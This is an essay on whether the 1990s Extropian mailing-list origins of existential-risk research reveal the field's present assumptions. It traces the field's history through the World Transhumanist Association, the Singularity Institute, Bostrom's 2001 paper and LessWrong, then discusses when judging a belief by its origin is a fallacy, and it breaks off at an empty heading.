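# Do the Extropian Origins of Existential-Risk Research Reveal What It Assumes Today?

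## What is the dispute about?

Existential-risk research is the study of dangers that could end human history or permanently ruin its prospects, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. In the 1990s, several of the field's founders took part in the Extropians list, an email discussion group for people who hoped to use technology to overcome ordinary human limits. Critics think we can learn something about the field today from this history. Defenders mostly answer that an idea's origin has no bearing on whether it is true.

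Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked in existential-risk research and is now probably its most persistent critic, told R.U. Sirius in a 2023 interview, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that the idea of existential risk included transhumanism from the start. Torres's essay for the online magazine Truthdig, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, also cites the Extropian mailing list. Extropianism was the first name of the organised transhumanist movement, and the list's members included Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote some of the field's founding papers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known person warning that AI will kill everyone.

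The reply comes from *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post about a Twitter thread in which Torres made a similar argument based on eugenics rather than the mailing list. The blogger accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from. The blogger adds that, by Torres's reasoning, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist.

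Torres and the blogger both leave something out. Torres can show who was talking to whom in the 1990s, but that doesn't settle which beliefs reached the people who joined the field twenty years later. The blogger lists four reasons Torres gave for grouping these movements together, and only descent from eugenics is an argument from origin. The others are that the movements share members, want a technological utopia and have influence in AI. The charge of genetic fallacy doesn't answer those three. The blogger does answer the point about utopia with the counterexample of Brian Tomasik, a writer in the same circles who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering and opposes colonising the universe. Dave Troy, another critic, had written that fears about AI originate in science fiction. Later in the post, the blogger objects that they come from smart people thinking about where AI is heading,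 which is also an appeal to origins, though a flattering one.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Definitions differ on the second part. The philosopher Toby Ord refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to *What are existential risks (x-risks)?*, people in AI safety usually mean extinction and only sometimes an outcome such as permanent global tyranny.

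Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and the present range of intelligence. Some supporters use the word far more broadly. In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) applies it to any thought or action that assumes the human condition is not fixed and that knowledge can improve it. That definition would include most of medicine, so calling a field transhumanist in this sense would convey very little about it.

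Extropianism is the mostly libertarian and strongly optimistic form of transhumanism that developed around the philosopher Max More from the late 1980s. Torres says it has mostly dissolved into its successors. Singularitarianism is the view that smarter-than-human intelligence is coming and that people should work to bring it about well. It is named after the "Singularity", a point at which technology changes too fast for humans to understand, perhaps because AI has begun to improve itself. Modern cosmists look forward to humans merging with machines, uploading their minds and spreading through space. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan treats cosmism as a near-synonym of extropianism.

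The other three movements are younger and larger. The rationalists are the online community that grew around Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI, much of it on LessWrong, the website he founded in 2009. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Its members pay for malaria nets as well as for research on AI. Longtermism, which emerged among effective altruists in the early 2010s, is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have a reason to consider extinction much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing.

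The acronym TESCREAL groups all seven movements into one bundle, with the R standing for rationalism. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined it in 2023, according to *TESCREAL*, a page by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Their paper on it appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Torres presents the word as a convenience, adopted because the draft kept repeating seven long names. It takes the initials roughly in the order in which the movements appeared.

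The Truthdig essay defines a "TESCREAList" loosely, as anyone with links to more than one of the seven movements, though a person can have such links without believing what a movement teaches. The essay attributes the same worldview to Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation. Globaia's digest of the 2024 paper, written for a general audience, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of the views. It also states that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies driving the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to match people across most intellectual tasks. The best-known version of the genealogy is therefore aimed primarily at the people building AGI. It includes existential-risk researchers because of their links to the same movements, even though they worry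 about AGI.

### Four conclusions from one history

Critics draw at least four conclusions from this past, sometimes within a single paragraph, and much of the confusion comes from sliding between them.

The most modest claim is that the history explains why the field exists. For example, someone might say that people study human extinction as a subject of its own because a circle of transhumanists thought the future could be immense and feared losing it. *The AI Doomers*, an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, includes a more sweeping version, in which all of today's talk of AGI and AI risk descends from the Extropians. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, also traces cryptocurrencies and effective altruism to the Extropians' mailing list. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, are more careful. They date the field to the last two decades and divide it into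 three waves, the first of which rested on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. But they also find that artists and scientists were thinking about natural causes of human extinction in the later nineteenth century.

Other critics want the history to show what researchers assume now. In their view, researchers who call something an existential catastrophe take for granted that a vast posthuman future would be a great good. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) similarly argue that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, and that this definition depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist ethics. (Utilitarianism, roughly, judges actions by the total well-being they produce.) Their claim is about a definition now in use, so anyone can examine it without historical research. Bareis, Ackerl and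 Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, likewise reviewed writing on existential risks from AI for its tacit assumptions.

Brennan, who otherwise criticizes Torres harshly, grants part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly every practical question, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would take for one party because they all believe in voting. But in Brennan's experience, plenty of effective altruists accept the arguments for worrying about AI and reject transhumanism. Another defender complains in *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* that critics have looked at some of longtermism's roots and ignored its practice.

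A much stronger conclusion is that the history removes the field's justification. On this view, nobody has good reason to fear extinction by AI, because the fear began as a story that science-fiction readers told one another. Troy comes close to this in the article that the *Against TESCREALISM* post attacks, but he also claims that no empirical evidence supports the fear. That claim has to be judged separately, because a lack of evidence would undermine the fear whatever its origin, and good evidence would still count even if the origin were disreputable. Ćirković defends the field without reference to its founders, arguing that no future of any kind, including the futures its critics want, is possible unless people manage the risks of extinction.

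The last argument is moral taint, that the field grew out of a forum where one of its founders posted racist remarks, and decent people should keep away from it. The evidence is a 1996 email in which Bostrom told the Extropians list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. When Bostrom learned that Torres had found the email, he published it himself with an apology. Torres then told the story and attacked the apology in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. But Torres allows that a single statement shouldn't define a person's life, and treats the email as background to what Bostrom wrote later. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the 2024 paper, goes further. It says that the ideals behind AGI have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that "as a result" many of the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among the people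 trying to build it. The philosopher Murilo Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, objects that the eugenics label makes Torres's opponents "sound reprehensible at the origin" before anyone has explained what the word means.

### What the same evidence can and cannot support

Suppose a historian proves that Bostrom and Yudkowsky formed their ideas on the Extropians list, and that the early institutes grew out of their work. That would explain much of why the field exists, though one could still ask whether astronomers or biologists would have founded something similar a few years later.

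This history would tell us much less about what researchers believe now. Yudkowsky is the easiest example. In January 2026 he met three other veterans of the Extropian mailing list, More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, for an online debate about the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report of the debate, describes him as a former evangelist for superintelligence who radically changed his mind. A reader who knew only what he wrote on the list in the late 1990s would get his present view of building superintelligence backwards. The list is even weaker evidence of what a biologist who joined the field last year to work on pandemics believes, and it makes more sense to read what the biologist writes. A historian could help by showing that some premise survives in a definition or a standard calculation that newcomers adopt without noticing it, but this would take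 much more evidence than a record of who subscribed.

Even if the historian is right, a critic who wants to show that the field is unjustified must also show that nothing else now supports its beliefs. Suppose the first person to warn about asteroid impacts did so because they loved disaster novels. Astronomers could still check the warning by measuring asteroids' orbits. Some claims about existential risk can be checked in a similar way, but others rest on judgements that nobody can check by measurement, and the history may matter more for those.

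To argue that the field is tainted by its origins, a critic must either identify a wrong that continues today or explain why later members are responsible for what earlier ones did. Proving that the field descends from the Extropians does neither. A critic could also criticise the field's present conduct without relying on its history, by documenting how its organisations treat people now.

Defenders sometimes make the opposite mistake. They show, correctly, that a racist email does not refute an argument about AI, but then write as though they had also shown that the field's idea of catastrophe involves no contestable ethical judgments. Nothing one says about the email addresses Cremer and Kemp's complaint about how the field defines catastrophe.

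### Why it matters outside the field

Twenty years ago this dispute would have involved a few hundred people, but the idea of existential risk has since reached lawmakers. Bareis and colleagues recount that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. A year later the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent advocate of taking that risk seriously, to chair a working group on its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

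Companies have also taken up the idea. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI, traces leading AI developers' published safety frameworks to the AI-safety community's way of assessing catastrophic harm. These frameworks set out which dangers oblige a company to act, and when. The paper starts from the community's genealogy, citing Gebru and Torres on its roots in eugenics, then objects that the frameworks' conditions for action leave out the harms the paper is concerned with.

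An official who reads such a paper needs to know which of the four conclusions it draws, because each calls for a different response. If the history only explains why the field exists, it need not change any rule. If researchers still assume that the main loss in a catastrophe would be the loss of a posthuman future, the official should examine how a framework defines catastrophe, since the public may not share that ranking. If a warning has lost its justification, that is a reason to repeal whatever depends on it. Moral taint would matter mainly for whom a government appoints and consults. *Whose Safety?* makes a separate objection, that the companies' frameworks leave out some harms. Anyone can test it by reading the frameworks, and it could be correct even if nobody who wrote them had heard of the extropians.

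## How did existential-risk research grow out of extropian and singularitarian groups?

In the late summer of 1988, two graduate students in Los Angeles, Max O'Connor and Tom Bell, printed 50 copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. O'Connor, who had come from Bristol by way of Oxford, soon renamed himself Max More as a reminder to keep improving. Bell also wrote as T.O. Morrow. In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes the magazine as a jumble of life extension, machine intelligence, space travel and uploading (copying a mind into a computer).

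*Extropy* ran to 17 issues. Judging by the contents lists on a wiki page, Reboil's *Extropy*, the editors took a while to settle on a subject. Issue 4, for example, had articles on monogamy, neural networks and what is wrong with death. The first version of More's Extropian Principles appeared in issue 6, in 1990. In issue 9 he published a second version and announced the launch of the Extropy Institute, which he and Morrow founded in 1992.

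By then they also had an email list, which opened in 1991 and mattered more than the magazine. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the sociologist James Hughes (2002) found that most self-described extropians had never met another one and took part only by email. The institute held its first conference in 1994 in Sunnyvale, California, where the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote on how robots would inevitably supersede humans. The journalist Ed Regis attended, and his article "Meet the Extropians" came out in *Wired* that October. Hughes credits the article with making the group far more visible.

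The Extropy Institute was still tiny in March 1995. *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story that month by Jim McClellan (1995) for the British newspaper *The Observer*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people checking the mailing list. The institute's headquarters was an upstairs room in More's apartment. More admitted that the institute was just scraping by, and what the extropians passed on to later organisations was not money.

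### Progress, government, death and danger

On 25 July 1996, More posted version 2.6 of the Principles to the list because many newer subscribers might never have read them. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) lists five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. More presented them as attitudes that extropians shared "to various degrees".

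More expected progress to bring greater intelligence, longer lives, more energy and more room, with people leaving Earth and "advancing without end". He treated optimism almost as a duty: Extropians were to acknowledge problems without dwelling on them, and to dismiss gloom. He also mentioned the Singularity, but only as something that "some of us" expected.

More thought people should have as little government as possible. He thought society was evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism and democracy, and towards a network of independent agents coordinated by markets. He rejected coercion even when it was meant to protect the person coerced, and he particularly resented officials who decided which self-experiments were safe enough. When McClellan asked about pollution, More proposed selling the oceans and the air, so that polluters would have to pay an owner.

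More treated death as an engineering problem. He wrote of "the absurdity of meekly accepting" natural limits to lifespan and supported research on ageing, with freezing the dead for later revival as a stopgap and uploading minds to computers as a long-term possibility. According to McClellan, More was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American company that offers such freezing.

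Max More wrote much less about danger. One sentence in the Principles favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but it ends by promising not to stifle progress or cringe before the unfamiliar. He reserved his harshest language for environmentalists who, in his words, hallucinate catastrophe and issue irresponsible predictions of doom. He did not discuss human extinction. But his reading list introduced subscribers to concern about new technology as well as optimism. Its first ten books included *The Ultimate Resource*, by Julian Simon, an economist who thought fears of scarcity were badly overblown, and *Engines of Creation*, in which Eric Drexler explained how molecular machines might be built and began to work out the dangers they would pose.

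Subscribers did not all accept the creed, either. Hughes reports an early 2002 poll of list participants in which 56% of those who answered called themselves libertarians or believers in anarchy or self-governance. About a fifth expected no sudden upheaval from technology. The creed also changed. In September 1998, More asked the list for criticism of a draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More 1998), and the following month he told subscribers that he had replaced Spontaneous Order with the milder Open Society.

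### Arguments about extinction on the list

Hughes wrote that subscribers occasionally raised the possibility of a technological catastrophe, and that others "generally waved off" the subject. He was helping to run a competing transhumanist organisation at the time, and had reason to make the extropians look careless. The surviving posts include many such dismissals, but they also show some subscribers continuing to press the subject despite them.

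In September 1996 subscribers were discussing the economist Robin Hanson's idea of a "Great Filter". Hanson argued that because we see no sign of other civilisations spreading through space, at least one step between dead matter and such a civilisation must be extraordinarily hard. Humans may have been lucky enough to pass that step already, perhaps at the origin of life, but if it lies ahead, nearly everyone who gets as far as we have fails. A subscriber called Hara Ra suggested that it might lie ahead, as ruthless AI or a vicious kind of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything.

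In *Re: The Great Filter*, a post to the extropians list, Hanson (1996) estimated that, on that assumption, humanity had one chance in 10 to the power of 20 of starting a wave of colonisation. He called this "a truly terrifying prospect" for an extropian and added that, if it were true, "we should become obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios." That is close to a programme for existential-risk research, written more than four years before Bostrom's paper on the subject. Hanson started from an extropian premise, since he feared that nobody would expand into the universe. But for the dangers themselves, he referred readers to *The End of the World* by the philosopher John Leslie, one of several people who had thought about extinction independently of the extropians.

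Eliezer Yudkowsky was on the list by that November. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to a technologist whose interview in *Fortune* had excited the subscribers. He complained that none of them had contacted the man, because the idea of "actually DOING something" was foreign to them.

Two years later, Yudkowsky was the list's pessimist. On 5 January 1999, in *Re: Major Technologies*, he argued with another subscriber, Billy Brown, about how the world was likely to end (Yudkowsky, 1999). Yudkowsky expected the first uses of nanotechnology to be entirely destructive. He thought military machines would beat any defence, and that countries with nuclear weapons might strike first rather than wait for a rival to build the machines. Brown thought the specialists were taking grey goo seriously enough, and that a nuclear war would kill huge numbers of people but set industry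 back only a couple of decades, after which there would still be a Singularity. Yudkowsky doubted that humanity would do any better on the second attempt.

The remedy Yudkowsky proposed in this exchange reads strangely now, because he later came to see such a machine as the main danger. Yudkowsky, who was 19, wrote that "humanity's primary hope of survival" was to build a superhuman AI before anyone built the nanotechnology. Brown wanted the machine to have a decent chance of being sane even if a truck hit Yudkowsky halfway through the project. Yudkowsky replied that sanity was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things, and that he had already written down most of the major precautions.

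That April, the list argued about grey goo again. Lyle Burkhead called it "an absurd fantasy". One subscriber replied, in *Re: LIST: the Gooies* (1999), that grey goo, plausible or not, was only one of many ways to do harm with molecular machines. Burkhead did expect humans to disappear eventually, as he expected rabbits to. In the same thread, Yudkowsky (1999) objected that the end of the Neanderthals had mattered infinitely more than the loss of a few million species of fish. That July, in *Re: The Extinction Challenge*, another subscriber considered whether a "malignant Singularity" could explain the apparent absence of alien civilisations, and thought it could not, since whatever destroyed one civilisation could still spread to its neighbours.

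Some of the group's heroes did not agree that human extinction would be bad. Goertzel recounts a 1993 exchange in which the critic Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of advanced robots. Moravec called those effects largely irrelevant, because people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Max More, by contrast, imagined a posthuman full of benevolence. Goertzel could not reconcile the two views and thought the contradiction was extropianism's core weakness.

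The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok read through the archive and kept finding that subscribers had already covered today's arguments about AI and existential risk in 1996 (*A double feature on the Extropians*, 2023). The topics match, but Hara Ra's warning about AI is only two or three sentences long, and nobody in these threads tries to estimate a probability from evidence or say what a government should do. The subscribers had a topic and some vocabulary, and a few of them kept bringing the topic up.

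### The World Transhumanist Association

The World Transhumanist Association was the first organisation to separate from the extropians, largely over politics and respectability. Nick Bostrom, who was on the extropians' mailing list by 1996, the year of his racist email, founded it in early 1998 with David Pearce, a British utilitarian who wanted to abolish suffering through biotechnology. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) explained that they wanted to include transhumanists of all political views and to develop a more academically respectable form of transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings.

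The association and the extropians had many people in common. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) was one of the association's two founding documents, and its 22 authors included More, Morrow and More's wife, the artist Natasha Vita-More. The early text, which Hughes reproduces, contains a sentence with no counterpart in More's Principles. It describes two possible tragedies: technophobia might prevent people from gaining the benefits of technology, or a war or accident involving advanced technology might leave no intelligent life. The association's FAQ went on to discuss how public policy might prevent such an extinction.

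Hughes considers this a sharp departure from the extropians. The two documents do differ sharply, but his claim is less convincing about the two groups of people, because three leading extropians put their names to the sentence about extinction. Their own Extropy Institute eventually included a question about the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence in its *Transhumanist FAQ*.

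The association also started a journal, the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Its first volumes, still listed on the contents page of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, included many familiar names. Moravec wrote in March 1998 about when computers would match the brain, Hanson wrote that June about whether a singularity was near, and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, contributed in December 1999. So the association took people and subject matter from the extropians and added a place to publish that looked like a scholarly journal.

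### The singularitarians set up on their own

Yudkowsky disagreed with the extropians about speed. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he began in 1996, he wrote that he had had enough of disease, torture, hunger and death, and that greater intelligence could end them all. The blog essay *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes it at length. He planned to write a "seed AI", a modestly intelligent program that could rewrite its own code, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. Goertzel explains that Yudkowsky saw no point in working separately on ageing, nanotechnology or space travel when a smarter mind could solve all three.

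In April 1999, in *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) invited extropians to a new mailing list for people who wanted to work towards this. He approved every subscription himself, and strangers could apply by giving "a reason why I should be begging you to join". On 1 September he was back on the old list with a practical question. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute had begun: who founded them, who paid, what volunteers did and what their charters contained. (Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded Foresight in 1986, two years before *Extropy*, to prepare the world for nanotechnology and make it safe.)

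The following year Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. In September 2000 Goertzel traced the institute to discussions on the singularitarian list. Its link to the extropians is unusually well documented. Yudkowsky recruited from them, asked them for advice on setting up an organisation and brought one of their topics to the institute. The institute was meant to build superhuman AI, and it became a centre of research on AI risk only as he changed his mind.

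Yudkowsky also started SL4, a mailing list named after "Shock Level 4", his term for the most startling future technologies. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, says the list split off from the extropians list so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking ideas, especially AGI. In an April 2001 reply on the extropians list, Arctic Fox (2001) directed people to SL4's archive to read about seed AI and how the Singularity Institute should handle the media. Relations between the lists stayed friendly, and when SL4 held its first live chat in February 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) thanked the Extropy Institute for lending its server in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*.

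### Bostrom's paper finds a journal

On 12 May 2001 Bostrom told the extropians list that he had a presentable version of a new paper, *Existential Risks*. Bostrom (2001) described existential risks as a category that had only recently emerged and placed them within the transition from a human to a "posthuman" society, a phrase he used in the abstract. He had already presented the paper at a Foresight gathering, and he told anyone going to Transvision, the transhumanists' conference in Berlin, that they would hear it again.

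He published it in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The editor, Mark Walker (2001), in *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, had announced the new name to the extropians list on 19 July 2001.

The critics' genealogy is strongest here. A founding text of the field circulated among transhumanist and futurist audiences before appearing in a journal that transhumanists had set up, and its author announced it to the extropians himself. Anyone who cites the paper today is citing work that came out of those groups, whether or not they know it.

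The dates are a bigger problem for Mollie Gleiberman's claim, in *Effective Altruism* (2023), that transhumanists adopted the language of safety to become respectable. Gleiberman treats Hughes's essay as an important strategy document, and Hughes did advise transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and take safety seriously. But he wrote this in 2002, six years after Hanson became alarmed about disaster and four years after the Declaration mentioned extinction. Hughes therefore can't have given transhumanists the idea of danger, though he may have persuaded people to talk about it more often or more publicly.

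### Oxford, the Summit and LessWrong

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, as part of a new school funded by the technology writer James Martin. Gleiberman groups it with the organisations that transhumanists created to distance themselves from the extropians. Sandberg joined the staff, so two regulars from the 1990s were now paid to study the future at Oxford. These people and Bostrom's 2002 paper came from the old network, but the institute's money and prestige came from outside it. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, when its board declared its mission "essentially completed", and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024.

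The Singularity Institute reached a larger public through events and blogs, and gained richer supporters, including Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. It helped to organise the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke alongside the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Later that year Yudkowsky began writing for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with Hanson. The two men had known each other's work since the extropians list. Yudkowsky's many posts on the blog became the core of LessWrong in 2009.

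A few readers moved from one forum to the next. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who helped inspire Bitcoin, posted to the extropians mailing list from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and to LessWrong from 2009. His posting history shows, in one person, the continuous descent that the critics describe. By 2009, however, newcomers could find LessWrong through a search engine and read it for years without hearing of the extropians.

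### Effective altruism comes in from the side

Effective altruism fits the story less well. Its name dates from 2011, when people at two young Oxford charities needed a name for the organisation that would contain them both. One of the charities, Giving What We Can, asked members to give away a tenth of their income and focused at first on global poverty. Its founders, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, drew heavily on Peter Singer's arguments about famine, which are older than *Extropy*.

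Gleiberman nonetheless calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her best evidence is a pair of fundraising texts from 2002 in which the Singularity Institute argued that donating to it was cost-effective. In one of them, it asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" This resembles effective altruism, which emerged nine years later. But fundraisers often claim to make good use of donations, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that Ord or MacAskill got their method from Yudkowsky.

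The evidence for a connection through Oxford is better. Before he founded Giving What We Can, Ord had written a paper with Bostrom on bias against changing the human condition, which Bostrom mentions in his history of transhumanism. Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom later shared offices. That connection gave the new movement colleagues, a place to meet and a set of arguments about the far future, while many of its early members came through LessWrong. Donors who had joined to fund malaria nets then heard the case for preventing extinction, and some began funding existential-risk research.

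### What the archives leave out

Later accounts of this history often disagree about dates. Posts and publications from the time settle most of the conflicts.

| Event | Best date | Date given elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First issue of *Extropy* | August or September 1988 (Goertzel) | 1989 (*How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*) |
| World Transhumanist Association | Early 1998 (Bostrom) | 1997 (Hughes) |
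| Extropian Principles 3.0 | October 1998 (More) | 2000 (Hughes) |
| *Journal of Transhumanism* renamed | By 19 July 2001 (Walker) | November 2004 (the journal's later history) |

The last conflict matters a little, because anyone who relied on the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History* would conclude that the journal was still called the *Journal of Transhumanism* when it published Bostrom's 2002 paper. The archive also needs checking, since one index of the list's messages, *Extropians*, includes a post dated February 2036, presumably because a computer's clock was wrong.

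The public archive of the extropians mailing list begins on 25 July 1996, when the list moved to a new server, so its first five years are missing. The group formed in those years, and reporters from *Wired* and *The Observer* visited it then. The surviving archive still holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to the LessWrong post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* gives the list only about 100 people, which is hard to reconcile with 2,000 authors or with McClellan's figure. The group's magazine was nearly lost too. An enthusiast, Deku-shrub, pieced most of it together in *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (2017), and readers were still offering to supply missing issues years later.

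The archives also include only people who posted. No public record shows who subscribed without writing, or how many of the researchers who entered the field after 2005 ever looked at the lists. The few clues suggest that many did not. Tabarrok, writing for effective altruists in 2023, presented the archive as a discovery. The person who built the interactive version quoted Wikipedia to explain the list, and then had to add a glossary.

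## When is it a mistake to judge a belief by its origin?

A researcher who has never read the extropians archive may still hold beliefs that began there. Critics count that origin against the beliefs. Defenders reply that this is the genetic fallacy, but that charge applies only to people who judge a claim solely by its origin. Many philosophers now accept that a belief's origin can be some evidence about whether to hold it, though they disagree about when.

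In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation" throughout Will Durant's popular history *The Story of Philosophy*. Reference works usually credit the present name, "the genetic fallacy", to a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. According to *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002), the name at first referred to the fairly narrow mistake of confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the history of how scientists arrived at it.

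In 1938 the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach introduced what are now the standard terms. He called the process by which a scientist comes upon an idea the context of discovery. The argument that shows how well the facts support the idea belongs to the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists believe in the ring because of many experiments. Anyone who treats a fact about discovery as though it settled a question of justification commits the genetic fallacy.

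Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, repeats the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach drew the distinction to rule out any difference between "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. If a scientist's identity has no bearing on whether a hypothesis is valid, the Nazis had no grounds for dismissing a Jewish physicist's work. Giere may well be right, but by Reichenbach's own standard, his motive neither supports nor weakens the distinction.

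*Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Boudry, 2021) gives a textbook example of the fallacy that also involves the Nazis. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and Hitler gave his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When other countries considered bans decades later, the tobacco industry pointed this out to discredit them. The argument was worthless, because the evidence that smoking causes cancer would be just as strong if the Nazi party had never existed. Defenders of existential-risk research would like to dismiss objections to its origins in the same way, but they can do so only as far as their evidence would be just as strong if the Extropians had never existed.

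### When an origin is evidence

In a Ouija séance, several people rest their fingers on a cup, which moves from letter to letter and spells out messages. Psychologists explain the movement by the ideomotor response, tiny muscle movements that people make without noticing. This explanation doesn't prove that there are no ghosts, but if the moving cup was your only reason for believing that a ghost was in the room, you no longer have a reason to believe it.

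Boudry concludes from cases like this that something is wrong with the whole idea of a genetic fallacy, since no principled line separates the reasons for a belief from its causes. This goes too far, because the term still describes the mistake of claiming to have settled a question after only changing the odds. As a reader commented under his post, it is a fallacy to conclude that God does not exist because psychologists can explain why people believe in him. Someone who only becomes less confident for that reason has not committed the fallacy.

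Klement sorted out which forms of this reasoning work. Suppose your neighbour believes that her cat is on the mat because she saw it there, in daylight, from a couple of metres away. You can reason that good eyesight at close range produces true beliefs much more often than false ones, so the cat is probably on the mat. You have judged her belief by its origin without making a mistake. The argument works only if you know which process produced the belief and that the process is reliable.

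It is much harder to argue from a bad origin that a belief is false. If the neighbour had consulted a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, her belief would be unjustified. But eight-balls are right about half the time, so you would have learned nothing about the cat. To conclude that she is wrong, you would need her belief to come from what Klement calls an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces false beliefs more often than true ones. He can think of only a few, such as a teenager's determination to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, or trust in an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions.

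The philosopher Margaret Crouch, who published a "limited" defence of genetic reasoning in 1993, had already considered a more serious candidate. According to Klement, she suggested that some feminist philosophers could be read as arguing that male bias shapes how men form certain beliefs, and that beliefs formed under this bias are usually false. If both claims were true, it would be legitimate to count such a belief's origin against it. Crouch thought this criticism had serious problems to overcome. The error rate is hard to establish, because a critic can't point to a bias and simply assume that it makes people wrong more often than chance would.

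A critic who argued that AI poses no serious danger because extropians once feared it would face the same difficulty, and would have to show that extropians who worried about technology were usually mistaken. Their known bias doesn't help the critic much, since Max More's Principles told extropians to dismiss gloom. Wishful thinking explains their confidence in a splendid future better than it explains Robin Hanson's alarm that humanity might never reach it. The critic could reply that predicting doom flatters the predictor, but this would need evidence too.

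Critics have a stronger position when defenders bring up the founders. People often argue that a belief is probably true because its truth best explains why so many people hold it. A moral philosopher might say, for example, that people's moral intuitions agree because they have all noticed the same moral facts. Klement points out that you can fairly answer such an argument with another explanation of the belief, even one that mentions the believers' culture or upbringing. This answer removes one argument for the belief but doesn't show that the belief is false.

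The *Against TESCREALISM* post attributes fears about AI to smart people and treats their worry as evidence that there is something to worry about. A critic may then answer that these people had read the same novels and spent years talking to one another on the same mailing lists. That might be a poor explanation of why they worry, but it does respond to the argument. A defender who wants to rule out all talk of origins also has to stop citing the founders' intelligence.

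Yudkowsky took a position close to Klement's in his 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy*. He noted that most of us can't check a chess computer's move, so we trust it because of how the computer arrived at it. He thought an idea's source is irrelevant when there is clear-cut evidence, like the evidence for benzene's ring, but that people without such evidence should pay attention to the source. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who had also posted to the extropians list, suggested calling this approach the "genetic heuristic".

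Yudkowsky also warned that people change their minds less often than they think. Someone who stops believing that God wrote the Bible may go on treating it as a store of ethical wisdom, without asking whether they would have found that wisdom if the book had been new to them. A longer version of *The Genetic Fallacy* includes his rule of thumb that you should be extremely suspicious if you still believe the early suggestions of a source you later rejected. Yudkowsky has himself rejected much of what he wrote in the 1990s about building superintelligence, so by his own rule he should look hard at whatever he kept.

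### The debunking argument

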